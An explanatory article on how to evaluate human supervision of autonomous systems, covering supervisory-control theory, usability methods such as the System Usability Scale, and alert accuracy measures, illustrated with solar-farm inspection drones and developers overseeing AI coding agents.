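# Measuring the usability and adequacy of autonomous systems for human supervisors

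## What supervisors do and what an evaluator measures

In supervisory control, a person sets goals for a machine, monitors it and intervenes when needed, while the machine runs its own control loop. In this loop, it repeatedly senses its surroundings, compares them with what the goal requires and acts to close the gap, without waiting for a human command. Pilots supervise an autopilot in this way, power-station staff supervise automatic plant controls, and programmers have begun to supervise software agents that write code for them. The machine or software is the autonomous system, and the person who oversees it is the supervisor, though much of the literature prefers "operator". Evaluators want to know whether the supervisor can work the interface and whether the system's support is sound and sufficient to get the task done.

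Sheridan and Hennessy (1984), in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, derive the term "supervisory control" from the way a manager works with staff. The manager gives general directives, and the staff turn them into detailed actions and report a summary of the results. In supervisory control, a computer takes the place of the staff. Nobody can follow everything that happens in a complex, partly automatic system, and Sheridan and Hennessy add that a supervisor may be unable to weigh every relevant factor even with all the information. The supervisor therefore depends on the information the system reports, which must be correct and timely.

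### Once round the loop

Suppose one supervisor, in a cabin at the edge of a solar farm, oversees several drones that inspect the panels for faults. Each drone carries a thermal camera because a faulty panel is often hotter or cooler than its neighbours. Sheridan and Hennessy divide a supervisor's work into five steps, and this supervisor performs all five on an ordinary day.

In the morning the supervisor plans which rows to inspect and in what order, and decides how much wind is too much. She then instructs the system by entering an area to cover and a battery level at which each drone must return. Once the drones are in the air, the onboard software flies them along the rows, holding height, correcting for gusts and marking panels whose temperature looks wrong. She monitors a display in the cabin that shows a map, the state of each battery and a growing list of suspect panels, and makes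 small adjustments as she goes. When glare off the glass leaves one drone circling the same row, she intervenes by sending it elsewhere or flying it by hand. In the evening she learns from the day by noting that the glare was worst around noon and changing the next day's plan.

These steps feed back into one another at different speeds. Monitoring and small adjustments follow each other almost at once, an intervention leads back to new instructions after a longer delay, and lessons reach the planning stage only at long intervals. *Automation*, Sheridan's later and shorter statement of the same scheme, lists diagnosis as a separate function between monitoring and intervening. This matters to an evaluator because a supervisor can notice that a drone is circling without knowing why.

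Under manual control, a pilot with a joystick is part of the control loop and has to act from moment to moment, and the equipment responds in a fixed way to each movement of the stick. A supervised system has some latitude in how it reaches the goal, so the same instruction can produce different behaviour on different days. The supervisor works intermittently and needs judgement more than manual skill. Unattended operation is the other extreme, where the drones would fly all day with nobody in the cabin and somebody would read the list of faults the next morning. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, call robots that need no human intervention an "interesting but ultimately marginal goal", because people want machines that do what they ask when they ask it.

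Supervisory control covers a wide range between those extremes. Sheridan and Hennessy's simplest example is a lift attendant who sees a passenger coming and presses the "door open" button to reverse the automatic closing. The attendant overrides that one action, and the rest stay automatic.

### Why a successful mission can hide a poor system

The most common way to judge a supervisor and a system is by mission effectiveness, or how well they achieve the task's goal together. Pina, Donmez and Cummings (2008) explain in *Selecting Metrics to Evaluate Human Supervisory Control Applications* that this can be measured as a time, a count of errors or a share of some larger goal. They cite an experiment in which people used several robots to clear objects from a maze before time ran out. The score was the number of objects collected minus the number of robots lost. At the solar farm, the natural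 score would be the share of faulty panels on the final list, perhaps with a deduction for a crashed drone. The farm's owner is paying for this result, and every evaluation needs to include it.

Mission success is a poor measure on its own, though, chiefly because people compensate. Donmez, Pina and Cummings, in *Evaluation Criteria for Human-Automation Performance Metrics*, point out that a mission can succeed by a poor process when humans adapt to make up for deficiencies in the design. Suppose the battery gauge for a group of drones reads too high. An experienced supervisor who has learned to call the drones home early still completes every inspection and gets a perfect score. The defect becomes apparent when a new supervisor takes over and trusts the gauge.

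A score also does little to help designers decide what to fix. In *Common Metrics for Human-Robot Interaction*, Steinfeld, Fong and colleagues describe robot competitions in a mock disaster site, where teams earn points for finding victims and lose points for penalties. The total does not separate what the robot did from what its human partner did. As one remedy, they suggest comparing the system's autonomy with the level it was designed for. If engineers built it for full autonomy and a person has to step in 20% of the time, it is only 80% effective by that standard, even when it finishes the task.

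Serious errors are also rare, even in experiments, so counting them may not reveal differences between designs. Pina and colleagues describe a study of sound alarms in which participants supervised either one simulated drone or four and had to respond when a drone strayed off course or ran late. The number of missed course deviations did not differ significantly between the alarm schemes, and nobody missed a late arrival. Reaction times did differ, and participants responded fastest when each of the two problems had its own continuous sound.

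In a more troubling case from the same report, active automated help improved people's results but reduced their understanding. Participants planned low-cost routes across the surface of the Moon or a planet with either active or passive help. Active help reduced errors in route cost and saved about 1.3 minutes, but it left people less able to answer questions about what they had just been working on, such as the position of the sun or how a change in conditions would affect a route's cost. It is unknown whether this loss of understanding would have hurt anyone once the automation failed, because the follow-up experiment, which included faulty automation, used only passive help.

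Luck also distorts the score. A supervisor who trusts a sound forecast, sends a drone over a distant row and loses it to a freak gust scores worse than one who ignores the forecast and gets the drone back safely. Sheridan and Hennessy recommend that evaluators reconstruct the choices a supervisor faced and what she knew at the time, and treat her actions as gambles that can fail through no fault of hers.

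Mission effectiveness is also useful as a check on the other measurements. If supervisors seem overloaded and poorly informed but the mission goes well, Pina and colleagues conclude that either the system is very robust or, more probably, something is wrong with the other measurements. This inference needs care, because we would also expect heavy effort and a good result when a skilled person is compensating for a bad design.

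### From robot scores to five classes of measure

In 2003 Olsen and Goodrich proposed measures based on human attention, to give designers something to improve. They measured how long a robot can operate without attention and how much attention it takes up, and used these to estimate how many robots one person could run at once, or "fan-out". Pina and colleagues objected that such figures describe the robot and do not necessarily explain how the human performs. In 2006 Steinfeld and colleagues sorted measures into human, robot and system categories, and put the supervisor's workload, situation awareness and understanding of the device in the human category. Pina and colleagues considered this a real advance, but said it lacked measures of how well people work with other people, or robots with other robots. They also wanted trust included among the common measures of human performance; Steinfeld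 and colleagues had listed it only for social robots, such as tour guides.

In 2008, Pina and colleagues proposed a classification of measures based on two linked loops. In one loop, the system acts on the world and senses the result. In the other, the supervisor reads the display and gives commands. Four of the five classes cover the loops, what leads to the supervisor's actions, and how well the person and machine work together. The fifth covers mission effectiveness.

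| Class of measure | What it covers | A question at the solar farm |
|---|---|---|
| Mission effectiveness | How well person and system together achieve the goal | Did the inspection find the faulty panels? |
| Behaviour of the system | Usability, adequacy, autonomy, self-awareness | Do the drones mark the right panels? |
| Behaviour of the human | How the supervisor divides attention, recognises problems, decides and acts | Does she turn first to the drone that most needs help? |
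| States that precede human behaviour | Workload, situation awareness, self-confidence, emotional state, fatigue, physical discomfort | Does she know where each drone is and what it is about to do? |
| Collaboration | Trust, the supervisor's mental model of the system, the system's model of the supervisor, teamwork among people or among machines | Does she believe the temperature warnings as far as they deserve? |

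Workload and situation awareness belong to the fourth class. Evaluators measure them separately from behaviour because the same behaviour can have different causes that need different remedies. Suppose two supervisors each leave a low-battery warning unanswered for a minute. The first was busy freeing another drone, while the second saw the warning but wrongly believed the drone was already on its way home. The first had too much workload, which is the demand a task places on a person's limited mental capacity. The second lacked situation awareness, which means perceiving what is happening, understanding it and anticipating what comes next. Fewer drones might help the first supervisor but would do little for the second, who needs a display that clearly shows each drone's destination.

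Workload depends on the person as well as the task, since a novice and an expert can experience the same demands very differently. Measuring workload can also distinguish between two systems that produce equally good results when one requires much more effort from the supervisor.

Trust is classed under collaboration because it concerns the relation between the supervisor and the system. Sheridan and Hennessy observed that a supervisor acts on how trustworthy the system seems, whatever its real merits. If she doubts a good fault detector, for example, she will spend time checking the panels herself.

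The things these classes measure affect one another. A change to the display alters where the supervisor looks, and so what she knows, the commands she gives and finally how the drones fly. Pina and colleagues therefore advise taking at least one measure from each class as a rule of thumb. When they reviewed four of their own laboratory's research projects, three finished and one under way, they found that none had measured the system's behaviour or collaboration, and they acknowledge that the added value of those two classes was still to be shown. In 2008 the case for the scheme rested on its model of supervision, with little experimental evidence that the extra measures were worth taking.

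### Four properties of the system

Within the neglected class of system behaviour, Pina and colleagues distinguish four properties. Usability is how easily, quickly and accurately the supervisor can learn and use the interface, how easily she remembers how to use it, and how satisfied she is with it. Adequacy is whether the system supports her accurately and reliably enough to complete the task. A drone interface that is pleasant to use but leaves half the faulty panels off its list is usable but inadequate. A fault detector can also be very accurate but hard to use because its findings are four menus deep.

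Autonomy is the system's ability to function independently. A drone that can route itself around a maintenance crane is more autonomous than one that stops and waits for instructions. More autonomy does not make the drone's list of faults more accurate, so a system can become more autonomous and remain inadequate.

Self-awareness, the fourth property, is the degree to which the system can accurately assess itself, and does not imply consciousness. The resulting estimate is more plainly called "self-assessment". Steinfeld and colleagues broke the property down into how well the system understands its built-in limits, such as what its sensors cannot detect; how well it monitors its health and progress and recognises departures from normal; and how well it detects, isolates and recovers from faults. They argue that the less a robot can recognise that it is in trouble, the more a human has to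 watch it. For example, a drone with a smeared lens might fly its whole route and mark every panel as healthy. It is highly autonomous, but it gives the supervisor no cue to step in.

### The same questions for software agents

The classification was developed for vehicles and robots, but it can also be applied to software. In *The Work Behind Delegation*, Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026) watched 19 experienced developers work with AI coding agents, programs that take a task description, plan their own approach, run commands and change files. Each developer worked on a task from a real project for about 40 minutes while thinking aloud, then drew a diagram of how they had supervised the agent. From the diagrams and recordings, the researchers expanded Sheridan's five steps into seven: plan, monitor, wait, review, teach, manual fix and update assets (storing recurring guidance for reuse). Waiting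 and reviewing are separate steps in this version, and teaching usually comes after the agent has produced something to correct. The resemblance to Sheridan's steps may partly reflect the study's design, since the researchers showed participants his scheme before asking them to draw, though they stressed that nobody had to follow it.

Developers who run several agents at once are in a similar position to the supervisor at the solar farm. *ParallelPilot* (2026) describes an interface for this work. In a controlled study, its 16 participants completed more tasks with the interface, ran more agents at once and spent less effort keeping track of them. Some also felt less familiar with the code once the tool had taken over the tracking. As with the route planner, output rose while some people's grasp of the work declined, and a count of finished tasks would not have shown that decline.

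*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that such counts are the norm, and that developers of AI agents largely measure success by speed, accuracy and throughput while treating human oversight as separate from the quality of the system. It is a position paper that draws on other people's studies. Its most worrying claim is that long use of automation erodes the skills that oversight needs. If that is right, a trial in the first week of use will make the system look better than it would later, because its supervisors still have the skills to catch its mistakes.

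## Measuring the usability of the interface

*What Is Usability?*, a chapter from Nielsen's 1993 textbook, lists the five traditional attributes of usability: learnability, efficiency, memorability, errors and satisfaction. Each needs its own test. Learnability is how easily people manage basic tasks the first time they use a design, so an evaluator at the solar farm could time a new supervisor sending her first drone to a row. Efficiency is how fast people work once they know the design. Memorability is how easily they regain their skill after a break, which the evaluator could test by bringing a supervisor back after a month away. For errors, Washington State University's *Notes from Jakob Nielsen Online* includes number, severity and ease of recovery. Recalling the wrong drone matters less if one click sends it back out. Satisfaction is how pleasant the design is to use.

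The importance of each attribute depends on the product. In Nielsen's example, learnability might matter most for a cash machine or a museum kiosk because many users are new to it. A drone supervisor is trained and uses the same screens every day, so efficiency matters for routine commands. But she may take manual control only a few times a year, and for those controls memorability and errors matter far more than speed.

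Pina and colleagues divide usability testing methods into three types. In predictive evaluation, experts review the design. In observational evaluation, researchers watch people use the interface, and in participative evaluation, they collect users' own reports.

### Inspection by experts

In a heuristic evaluation, usability specialists check each element of an interface against established principles, or "heuristics", such as keeping people informed of what the system is doing, using the same word for the same thing and making mistakes easy to undo. At the solar farm, three specialists might separately check the map, the battery display, the list of suspect panels and the control buttons, so that they do not influence one another. One might notice that the same command is labelled "Return" on the map and "Home" on the control panel. Another might see that "Recall all" sits next to "Recall"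 and takes effect without confirmation. The specialists then merge their lists and rate each problem by how often it would occur and how much harm it could do.

Having specialists inspect the interface is cheap and requires no supervisors, so designers can do it before the software works. But the specialists know interfaces better than they know drones. They may object to a crowded screen that an experienced supervisor can read at a glance, or approve an alarm that a supervisor could not hear over other alarms.

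A cognitive walkthrough starts from a task instead of a screen. The evaluators write down the correct sequence of actions and go through it as a newcomer would. For example, to free a drone that is circling in the glare, the supervisor must select the drone, pause it, choose a new row and confirm. At each step, the evaluators ask whether she would know that the action is needed, notice the control, connect it with her goal, and see afterwards that it worked. In this example, the interface fails at the pause because nothing on the screen indicates that a drone must stop before it can take a new route. A newcomer would choose a row, see no response and probably choose it again. The method is good at finding obstacles to learning, but only in the tasks the evaluators included.

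### Watching people use it

Think-aloud testing uses a real newcomer instead of an imagined one. The Washington State University notes recommend finding representative users, giving them representative tasks, and keeping quiet while they talk. The evaluator at the farm would recruit working supervisors rather than the engineers who built the display, and ask one of them to free the circling drone while saying what she is thinking. Suppose she presses "Recall", says she cannot tell whether it worked, and presses it again. The confirmation had appeared on a status board on the other side of the screen. A click log would record both presses but not why she pressed the button again.

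However, Pina and colleagues point out that talking can interfere with the task, and that the results depend on how well a person puts thoughts into words. In a cabin full of audible alarms, it may be better to record the session and ask the supervisor to comment on the replay, although she will have forgotten some of her reasons by then.

Users' comments can also reveal problems with a design that measuring speed alone would miss. *FleetScape* (Xu, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) describes an interface for supervising drones that inspect buildings. The pilot wears a mixed-reality headset, which overlays computer graphics on the room, and sees a miniature three-dimensional model of the site with the drones moving around it. In early versions, selecting a drone made the model centre on it, rotate, zoom in and follow it. This got pilots to the controls faster, but they reported losing track of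 the wider mission, so the designers replaced it with a gentler zoom.

### The System Usability Scale

The best-known usability questionnaire is the System Usability Scale, or SUS, which John Brooke published in 1996. It has ten statements, and users rate their agreement with each from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Odd-numbered statements praise the system and even-numbered ones criticise it. An odd item therefore earns the rating minus 1, an even item earns 5 minus the rating, and multiplying the total by 2.5 gives a score from 0 to 100:

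$$\text{SUS} = 2.5\left[\sum_{i\ \text{odd}}(r_i-1)+\sum_{i\ \text{even}}(5-r_i)\right]$$

Suppose one supervisor at the solar farm likes the drone interface and alternates between 4 and 2, while a colleague in a hurry ticks 4 for every item.

| Statement, in short | First supervisor | Points | Hurried colleague | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. I would use it often | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| 2. It is needlessly complex | 2 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
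| 3. It is easy to use | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| 4. I would need technical help | 2 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| 5. Its functions fit together well | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| 6. It is too inconsistent | 2 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| 7. Most people would learn it fast | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| 8. It is cumbersome | 2 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| 9. I felt confident using it | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| 10. I had to learn a lot first | 2 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Total points | | 30 | | 20 |
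| SUS score (total × 2.5) | | 75 | | 50 |

The colleague's contradictory answers largely cancel out, which is one advantage of mixing praise and criticism.

Brooke offered little evidence for the System Usability Scale (SUS). *Item Benchmarks for the System Usability Scale* (Lewis and Sauro, 2018) reports that he had 20 people rate two software systems, one known to be easier than the other, on 50 statements, and kept the ten that best distinguished the two systems. *System Usability Scale (SUS)* (2025), an entry in the HRI Scale Database, a catalogue of questionnaires for research on human-robot interaction, found no test of reliability (the consistency of the scale's measurements) or validity in Brooke's original paper. Later researchers supplied much of the missing evidence. Lewis and Sauro cite several studies that put the scale's reliability at about 0.90, above the usual minimum of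 0.70.

An evaluator interprets a score of 75 by comparing it with the scores of other products. It does not mean that the interface is 75% usable, or that three-quarters of supervisors like it. Sauro and Lewis used 241 industrial studies and surveys to build a grading curve on which 68 is average and 75 earns a B, between the 70th and 79th percentiles. MeasuringU, Sauro's research firm, puts 75 at the 73rd percentile. An older scale with fixed bands, by Bangor and colleagues, would make it a C. If a group of supervisors averages 75, the evaluator can conclude that they rated the interface better than users rated most products in the database. A 75 from one supervisor is much weaker evidence, because the percentiles rank the averages of whole studies.

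Most of those products were probably nothing like a drone console. Lewis and Sauro warn that average scores vary widely between types of product; Excel, for example, scores fairly low and Gmail fairly high. *VIGIL* (2026) reports a score of 86.2, an A+ on the curve, for an AI system that handles office IT support. A drone console that scores 75 could still be better designed, since its users have a harder job. Most evaluators would learn more by comparing two versions of the same console, rated by similar supervisors after the same tasks.

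The ten statements also don't cover returning to the interface after a break, how many mistakes the user made, or whether she could undo them. Confidence raises the score whether or not it is justified. In *Freehand Sketching for End-User Programming of Robot Swarms* (2026), a study of an interface for directing groups of robots, participants averaged 4.40 out of 5 for confidence, above the 4.25 that Lewis and Sauro give as the benchmark for a system with an overall score of 80. This average doesn't show whether the participants were right to be confident. At the solar farm, a supervisor who trusts a battery gauge that reads too high will give the interface a better score than a colleague who has found the fault.

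Other instruments cover some of these gaps. A workload questionnaire such as NASA-TLX measures how hard the supervisor had to work, and a rating scale for unmanned-vehicle displays helps diagnose whether a display supports the task.

### Where the supervisor looks and clicks

Measures of attention do not depend on the supervisor's opinion. An eye tracker records where she looks, and the evaluator divides the screen into areas such as the map, the camera picture and the battery display. Dwell time is how long her gaze stays within an area, often expressed as a share of the session. Glance frequency is how many times per minute she looks at that area.

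Suppose a drone supervisor spends six minutes of a ten-minute trial looking at the map and 30 seconds, in five glances, looking at the batteries. The batteries get 5% of her dwell time and one glance every two minutes on average. If a drone can go from a low-battery warning to a forced landing in 90 seconds, she checks them too seldom, and the display needs an alarm or a more prominent gauge. Her glances also average six seconds, which is long for reading a number. She may be comparing the drones carefully, or the print may be too small.

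Clicks are easier to record, because the software can log them without special equipment. Pina and colleagues describe TRACS, a technique that plots every click on a grid, with the functions of the interface along one axis and the kinds of information along the other. Circles grow with repeated actions, and lines join consecutive actions, so an evaluator can see whether two people work differently. Pina and colleagues recommend click measures for interactive work but not for supervisory monitoring, because a supervisor can watch attentively for several minutes without touching anything.

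With several drones, switching time also matters. This is how long the supervisor takes to choose the next drone after finishing with another. If she releases one drone at 10:14:05 and selects another at 10:14:17, the gap in the log is 12 seconds. She may spend some of that time usefully looking at the map, so a shorter gap is not always better. The same difficulty affects all these measures, because the ideal way to divide attention is usually unknown. Pina and colleagues suggest comparing supervisors with an expert or with the best performer when an optimum cannot be calculated.

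Eye tracking also cannot show whether a supervisor understands what she looks at. Pina and colleagues list the limited correlation between gaze and thinking among the method's main weaknesses. A supervisor can keep looking at a battery gauge that reads 30% while thinking about the drone she has just freed, and the tracker will record this as attention to the batteries. To find out what she took in, the evaluator has to ask her or see what she does next.

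### Pleasant on a calm day, poor in an emergency

All these methods can miss the situation that matters most. An interface may be quick and pleasant in routine operation but fail when three drones lose their position at once. Questionnaires are especially prone to this problem because ratings depend on the tasks people have just done. Lewis and Sauro cite several studies in which people who completed their tasks gave higher SUS scores than those who did not. A trial made up of easy tasks is therefore likely to overstate the interface's usability.

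The FleetScape experiment gives some idea of the gap between how usable pilots find an interface and how much they know about their drones while using it. Six expert pilots each flew three simulated seven-minute inspections, with 5, 10 and 15 drones in varying order. Some drones lost their GPS position and stopped until the pilot stepped in. The researchers paused each flight three times, twice during GPS faults, hid the display and asked the pilot what was happening, a common test of situation awareness. After the last flight, the pilots rated the interface 5.5 out of 7 for ease of use and 6 out of 7 for their intention to use it in future. Yet their average score on questions about the drones' status and safety, where 1 is perfect, was 0.86 with 5 drones, 0.63 with 10 and 0.61 with 15.

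The pilots also rated their awareness and workload after each flight. As the fleet grew, they reported lower awareness and higher workload, so they knew they were struggling. Evaluators can therefore detect the problem through self-reports if they ask after each condition, but not through a single question about ease of use at the end of the day.

Multiplying the average number of inspection points covered per drone by the size of the fleet gives about 198 points with 5 drones, 382 with 10 and 480 with 15, out of 532. Coverage more than doubled while the pilots' understanding of the fleet's safety declined, so judging the interface by completed work would have led to the opposite conclusion. The pilots' answers also showed a difference between seeing and understanding. With 15 drones instead of 5, they were better at naming the buildings where drones were working (0.80, up from 0.65) but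 worse at saying how many buildings had finished surfaces (0.58, down from 0.85). Part of the improvement may be an artefact, because there were only five buildings, and with 15 drones "all of them" would often have been a good answer.

Six pilots are too few for firm conclusions, and the experiment tested only one interface, so we don't know whether a conventional screen would have done better or worse. Larger fleets were harder both because of their size and because GPS faults became more frequent as the fleet grew. Xu and colleagues add that they tested routine inspections, not emergencies, and that pilots may feel less is at stake in a simulator.

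Evaluators can meet the objection by including an emergency in the test. They would first collect rare events from incident records and supervisors, then choose those that could do serious harm or that need seldom-used controls. Xu and colleagues mention a low battery combined with GPS loss as an event that alerts should prioritize, and it would make a good scenario for the solar farm. After 20 quiet minutes, one drone loses its position over the access road with its battery nearly empty, while another sends a harmless warning from the far end of the site. Before the trial, the evaluator defines success, for instance that the supervisor turns to the endangered drone first and takes control within 15 seconds without recalling the wrong one. The supervisor would fill in the questionnaire after the quiet period and again after the emergency, and return a month later for a different emergency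 that needs the same controls.

A scenario can surprise each person only once, so comparing two displays requires either separate groups or several equally difficult scenarios. Even then, participants expect something to go wrong and are probably more alert than they would be during ordinary work. Scenarios also cover only the failures their designers imagined. They can show that an interface is unfit for a known emergency, but success in three scenarios is weak evidence that the interface will work in a fourth.

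### Noticing a problem and knowing what to do about it

The supervisor must notice what needs her attention and also be able to act on it. *ParallelPilot*, the interface for developers who run several coding agents at once, helps with noticing. Its planning page identifies tasks that depend on each other or change the same file. A logger keeps a summary of each agent's work, and a dashboard shows every agent as a card that changes colour and blinks when the agent needs an answer.

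In the controlled study, each participant spent up to 20 minutes on a small app with the interface and up to 20 on another without it. The researchers balanced the order and the pairing of apps. With the interface, participants completed an average of 5.69 of the six tasks, against 4.19 without it, and finished 63% more tasks per minute. On seven-point scales, their ratings rose from 4.44 to 5.56 for ease of use and from 3.63 to 6.19 for noticing when an agent had finished or needed them.

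Participants' ability to redirect the agents did not clearly improve. Their ratings rose from 3.94 to 4.13 for successful interventions and from 3.94 to 4.31 for feeling in control, but neither difference was statistically significant. Nine of the 16 participants saw no difference in how easy it was to verify the agents' output. One described tending to keep going forward, asking fewer follow-up questions and inspecting less closely.

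With 16 people, a small benefit to control could have gone undetected. The bigger uncertainty is the quality of the work. The researchers checked that each reported task corresponded to a change in the code, but did not require participants to review the code and did not measure how accurately they verified it. The 63% is therefore a gain in speed, and participants may have achieved some of it by checking less. Training may also explain some of the gain, because participants watched a five-minute introduction to the interface and the supervision practices behind it. However, six of the eight people who used the interface first said they later applied what they had learned when working without it, which would make the measured gain an underestimate.

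### What people do when nobody sets the task

The researchers chose the tasks in both experiments, but at work people decide for themselves which parts of an interface to use. Interviews about real projects can uncover habits that researchers would not think to ask about in a questionnaire. Before designing *ParallelPilot*, its developers interviewed 14 programmers, who shared their screens and explained their set-ups. Ten had arranged their windows so that they could see every agent at a glance. Even so, some found that an agent had been waiting for an answer for some time, and the blinking cards are meant to solve this problem.

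*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews of about an hour each with 17 experienced developers on what they do before, during and after an agent works. It identifies four kinds of oversight: setting limits in advance, planning together with the agent, monitoring it as it works, and reviewing the result. The developers did little monitoring, and most never actively looked at the agent's reasoning. If an evaluator had asked, they might have rated the live activity log easy to read without ever relying on it.

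The interviews also showed that developers took shortcuts when reviewing an agent's work. Some checked the agent's plan and assumed that the agent had followed it. Many treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct, or skimmed the agent's summary of its changes. One had shipped a feature in a programming language he had not known a month before. He had read every line and said the code "looked legit". A satisfaction score would not distinguish him from someone who understood the code. Another developer found that an agent rarely got back on track after a correction, so she stopped it, rewrote the instructions and started again. In a log, this would look like two ordinary runs, even though she had given up on redirecting the agent.

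Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed people about their work but did not watch them do it. Twelve of the 17 participants worked at the same company as the researchers. Most gave their agents small tasks, which may be why they saw little need to monitor them. Interviews are most useful for finding out what to test. For example, if a drone supervisor says she keeps her own battery list on paper, the next trial should include a faulty battery gauge and a supervisor without such a list.

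## Measuring whether the system is adequate for the task

A supervisor can find an interface quick, pleasant and easy to learn even when its information is wrong or too limited to help her. In an experiment in *Modified Cooper Harper Scales for Assessing Unmanned Vehicle Displays* (Donmez, Brzezinski and colleagues, 2008), participants sent a simulated drone along a canal to look for ships. They picked a spot on a map, created a search task and accepted the plan that the software proposed. The hard part was deciding where to look, and the display didn't help with that. One participant wrote that the display was fine and that finding the ships was up to the user. Another described the display as very simple, "which is also good", but said her search was random and succeeded mostly by chance. A third noticed that the software's plan merely repeated the route she had already chosen.

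Wrong information can be hard to spot. A usability questionnaire, for example, will probably not reveal that a list of suspect panels leaves out many of the faulty ones, because the list is as easy to use as a complete one. To find the omissions, the evaluator has to compare the list with the panels themselves. Pina and colleagues therefore assess adequacy mainly through objective measures of accuracy and reliability, and recommend supervisors' ratings as a complement.

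### Counting right and wrong alerts

Suppose the drones inspect 1,000 panels, of which 20 are faulty. The software marks 90% of the faulty panels and 5% of the healthy ones as faulty.

| | Faulty panels | Healthy panels | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 18 | 49 | 67 |
| No alert | 2 | 931 | 933 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

The hit rate is the share of faulty panels that the software marks, here 18 out of 20. The false-alarm rate is the share of healthy panels that it marks, here 49 out of 980. Accuracy is the share of all its judgements that are correct, here 94.9% (18 faulty panels marked and 931 healthy panels left unmarked, out of 1,000). Software that never marked anything would be 98% accurate on the same farm, so high accuracy doesn't show that the software can find faults.

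The supervisor sees only the alerts, so the most important figure for her is the predictive value, the share of alerts that are right. Here it is 18 out of 67, or about 27%. If *h* is the hit rate, *f* the false-alarm rate and *p* the proportion of panels that are faulty, then

$$\text{predictive value}=\frac{hp}{hp+f(1-p)}$$

Most alerts are wrong because healthy panels outnumber faulty ones by 49 to 1, so a 5% false-alarm rate produces more false alerts than there are real faults. Even a perfect hit rate would raise the predictive value to only 29%. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 1% would raise it to about 65%.

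The same software would look much better on a farm with more faults. If a hailstorm damaged 200 of the 1,000 panels, the software would produce 180 correct alerts and 40 false ones, so 82% of its alerts would be correct. A manufacturer who tested it on equal numbers of faulty and healthy panels could truthfully report that 95% were correct. An evaluator therefore needs the hit rate, the false-alarm rate and the proportion of faults at the site where people will use the system. She should also check what a quoted "false-alarm rate" means, since some people use the term for the share of alerts that are false, which is 73% in this example instead of 5%.

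Reliability is whether the system keeps performing this well from flight to flight. A detector might find 95% of faults in the morning and 60% at noon, when glare is worst, so evaluators should report results separately for each condition. In experiments on automated alerts, "60% reliable" usually means only that the automation is right 60% of the time.

The hit rate is also hard to measure in the field. An electrician can test all 67 marked panels in a day or two, but the two faults the software missed are among the 933 unmarked panels. If he tested 100 of those at random, he would find neither fault about 80% of the time, and might conclude that the software misses nothing. It is better to include many panels with known faults in the trial, because a result of 18 hits out of 20 is compatible with a true hit rate anywhere from about 70% to 97%.

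### Fewer false alarms, at a price

Designers can reduce false alarms by requiring a larger temperature difference before the software marks a panel. Suppose a stricter setting lowers the hit rate to 70% and the false-alarm rate to 1%. The supervisor would then get about 24 alerts, of which 14 are correct, and the software would miss six faults instead of two. If each alert takes two minutes to check, she would spend 48 minutes on them instead of 134. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much harm a missed fault does. The looser setting finds four more faults but adds about 21 minutes of checking for each. That time is well spent if a fault can start a fire, but hard to justify if it only lowers output slightly until the next inspection.

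Another option is to photograph each panel three times and mark it only if at least two pictures look wrong. If the errors in the three pictures were independent, the hit rate would rise to 97% and the false-alarm rate would fall to 0.7%, so nearly three-quarters of alerts would be right. In practice, a dirty patch would probably look wrong in every picture, so the gain would be smaller.

The number of false alarms depends heavily on such settings, so it is not a fixed property of a device. *From perception to response* (2026), a review of wearable monitors for hospital patients, makes this point and recommends publishing the numerator and denominator behind any predictive value, and the method for deciding which alerts were true. For the solar farm, that means stating "18 of 67 alerts, confirmed by an electrical test" and recording the temperature threshold.

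### What supervisors do when most alerts are wrong

An alert with a 27% chance of being right can still be worth checking. If a test costs $10 and an undetected fault costs $200, each check saves an average of about $44 after the cost of the test, so the supervisor should check every alert. However, people may not keep checking after 49 checks that found no fault.

False alarms are similarly common in intensive-care wards. According to *Degree of Alarm Fatigue and Mental Workload of Hospital Nurses*, between 72% and 99% of alarms there are false, so the solar farm's 73% would be near the low end of the range. *The Impact of Frequent Alarm Exposure on Intensive Care Nurses* (2026) cites a survey in which 93% of nurses said alarm fatigue had led to silencing or ignoring alarms. In another review, *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* (2026), 30 of the 48 studies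 that examined alerts reported mainly negative effects, 14 reported positive effects and four were mixed. In some hospitals, staff deliberately switched the alarms off. Most of this evidence comes from surveys and from wards that differ in many other ways, so it shows that the problem is common but not how much of it false alarms cause.

Experiments can separate the effects of false alarms and misses. Researchers use "compliance" for acting on an alert and "reliance" for leaving the task to the system while it is silent. In two experiments by Dixon and Wickens, participants flew a simulated drone while searching for targets and watching the drone's gauges, with an automated aid that warned of faults. Participants dealt with system failures less well when an unreliable aid was prone to false alarms. When it was prone to misses, their other tasks suffered instead, presumably because they kept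 checking the gauges themselves. In *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, Wickens, Dixon and colleagues tracked people's eyes under four conditions: no aid, a perfect aid, and two aids that were right 60% of the time, one prone to false alarms and the other to misses. The results were consistent with this explanation.

Two systems with the same accuracy can therefore harm the supervisor's work in different ways. If she ignores alerts, the evaluator should look at the false alarms. If she keeps studying thermal pictures that the software has cleared, she may have learned that it misses faults. The psychological explanation for these behaviors is less certain. Jackson, Sato and colleagues (2026), in *Automation Error Bias, Trust, and Dependence Behaviors*, point out that false alarms and misses may affect trust differently, or that people may notice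 one kind of error more than the other.

A medical study gives the clearest sign that false alarms can cancel out the benefit of a high hit rate. *A prospective comparison of two computer aided detection systems* covers about 3,000 patients whose doctors looked for growths in the bowel, some with the help of one of two AI detectors. Both detectors reacted in under a second and found 100% of the growths when assessed on their own, so they would have seemed equally good if only the hit rate had been measured. But only the detector with fewer false alarms, at 0.6%, significantly improved the doctors' results over working without help. The two products may have differed in other ways, and the doctors were already good at finding growths, which left less room for improvement.

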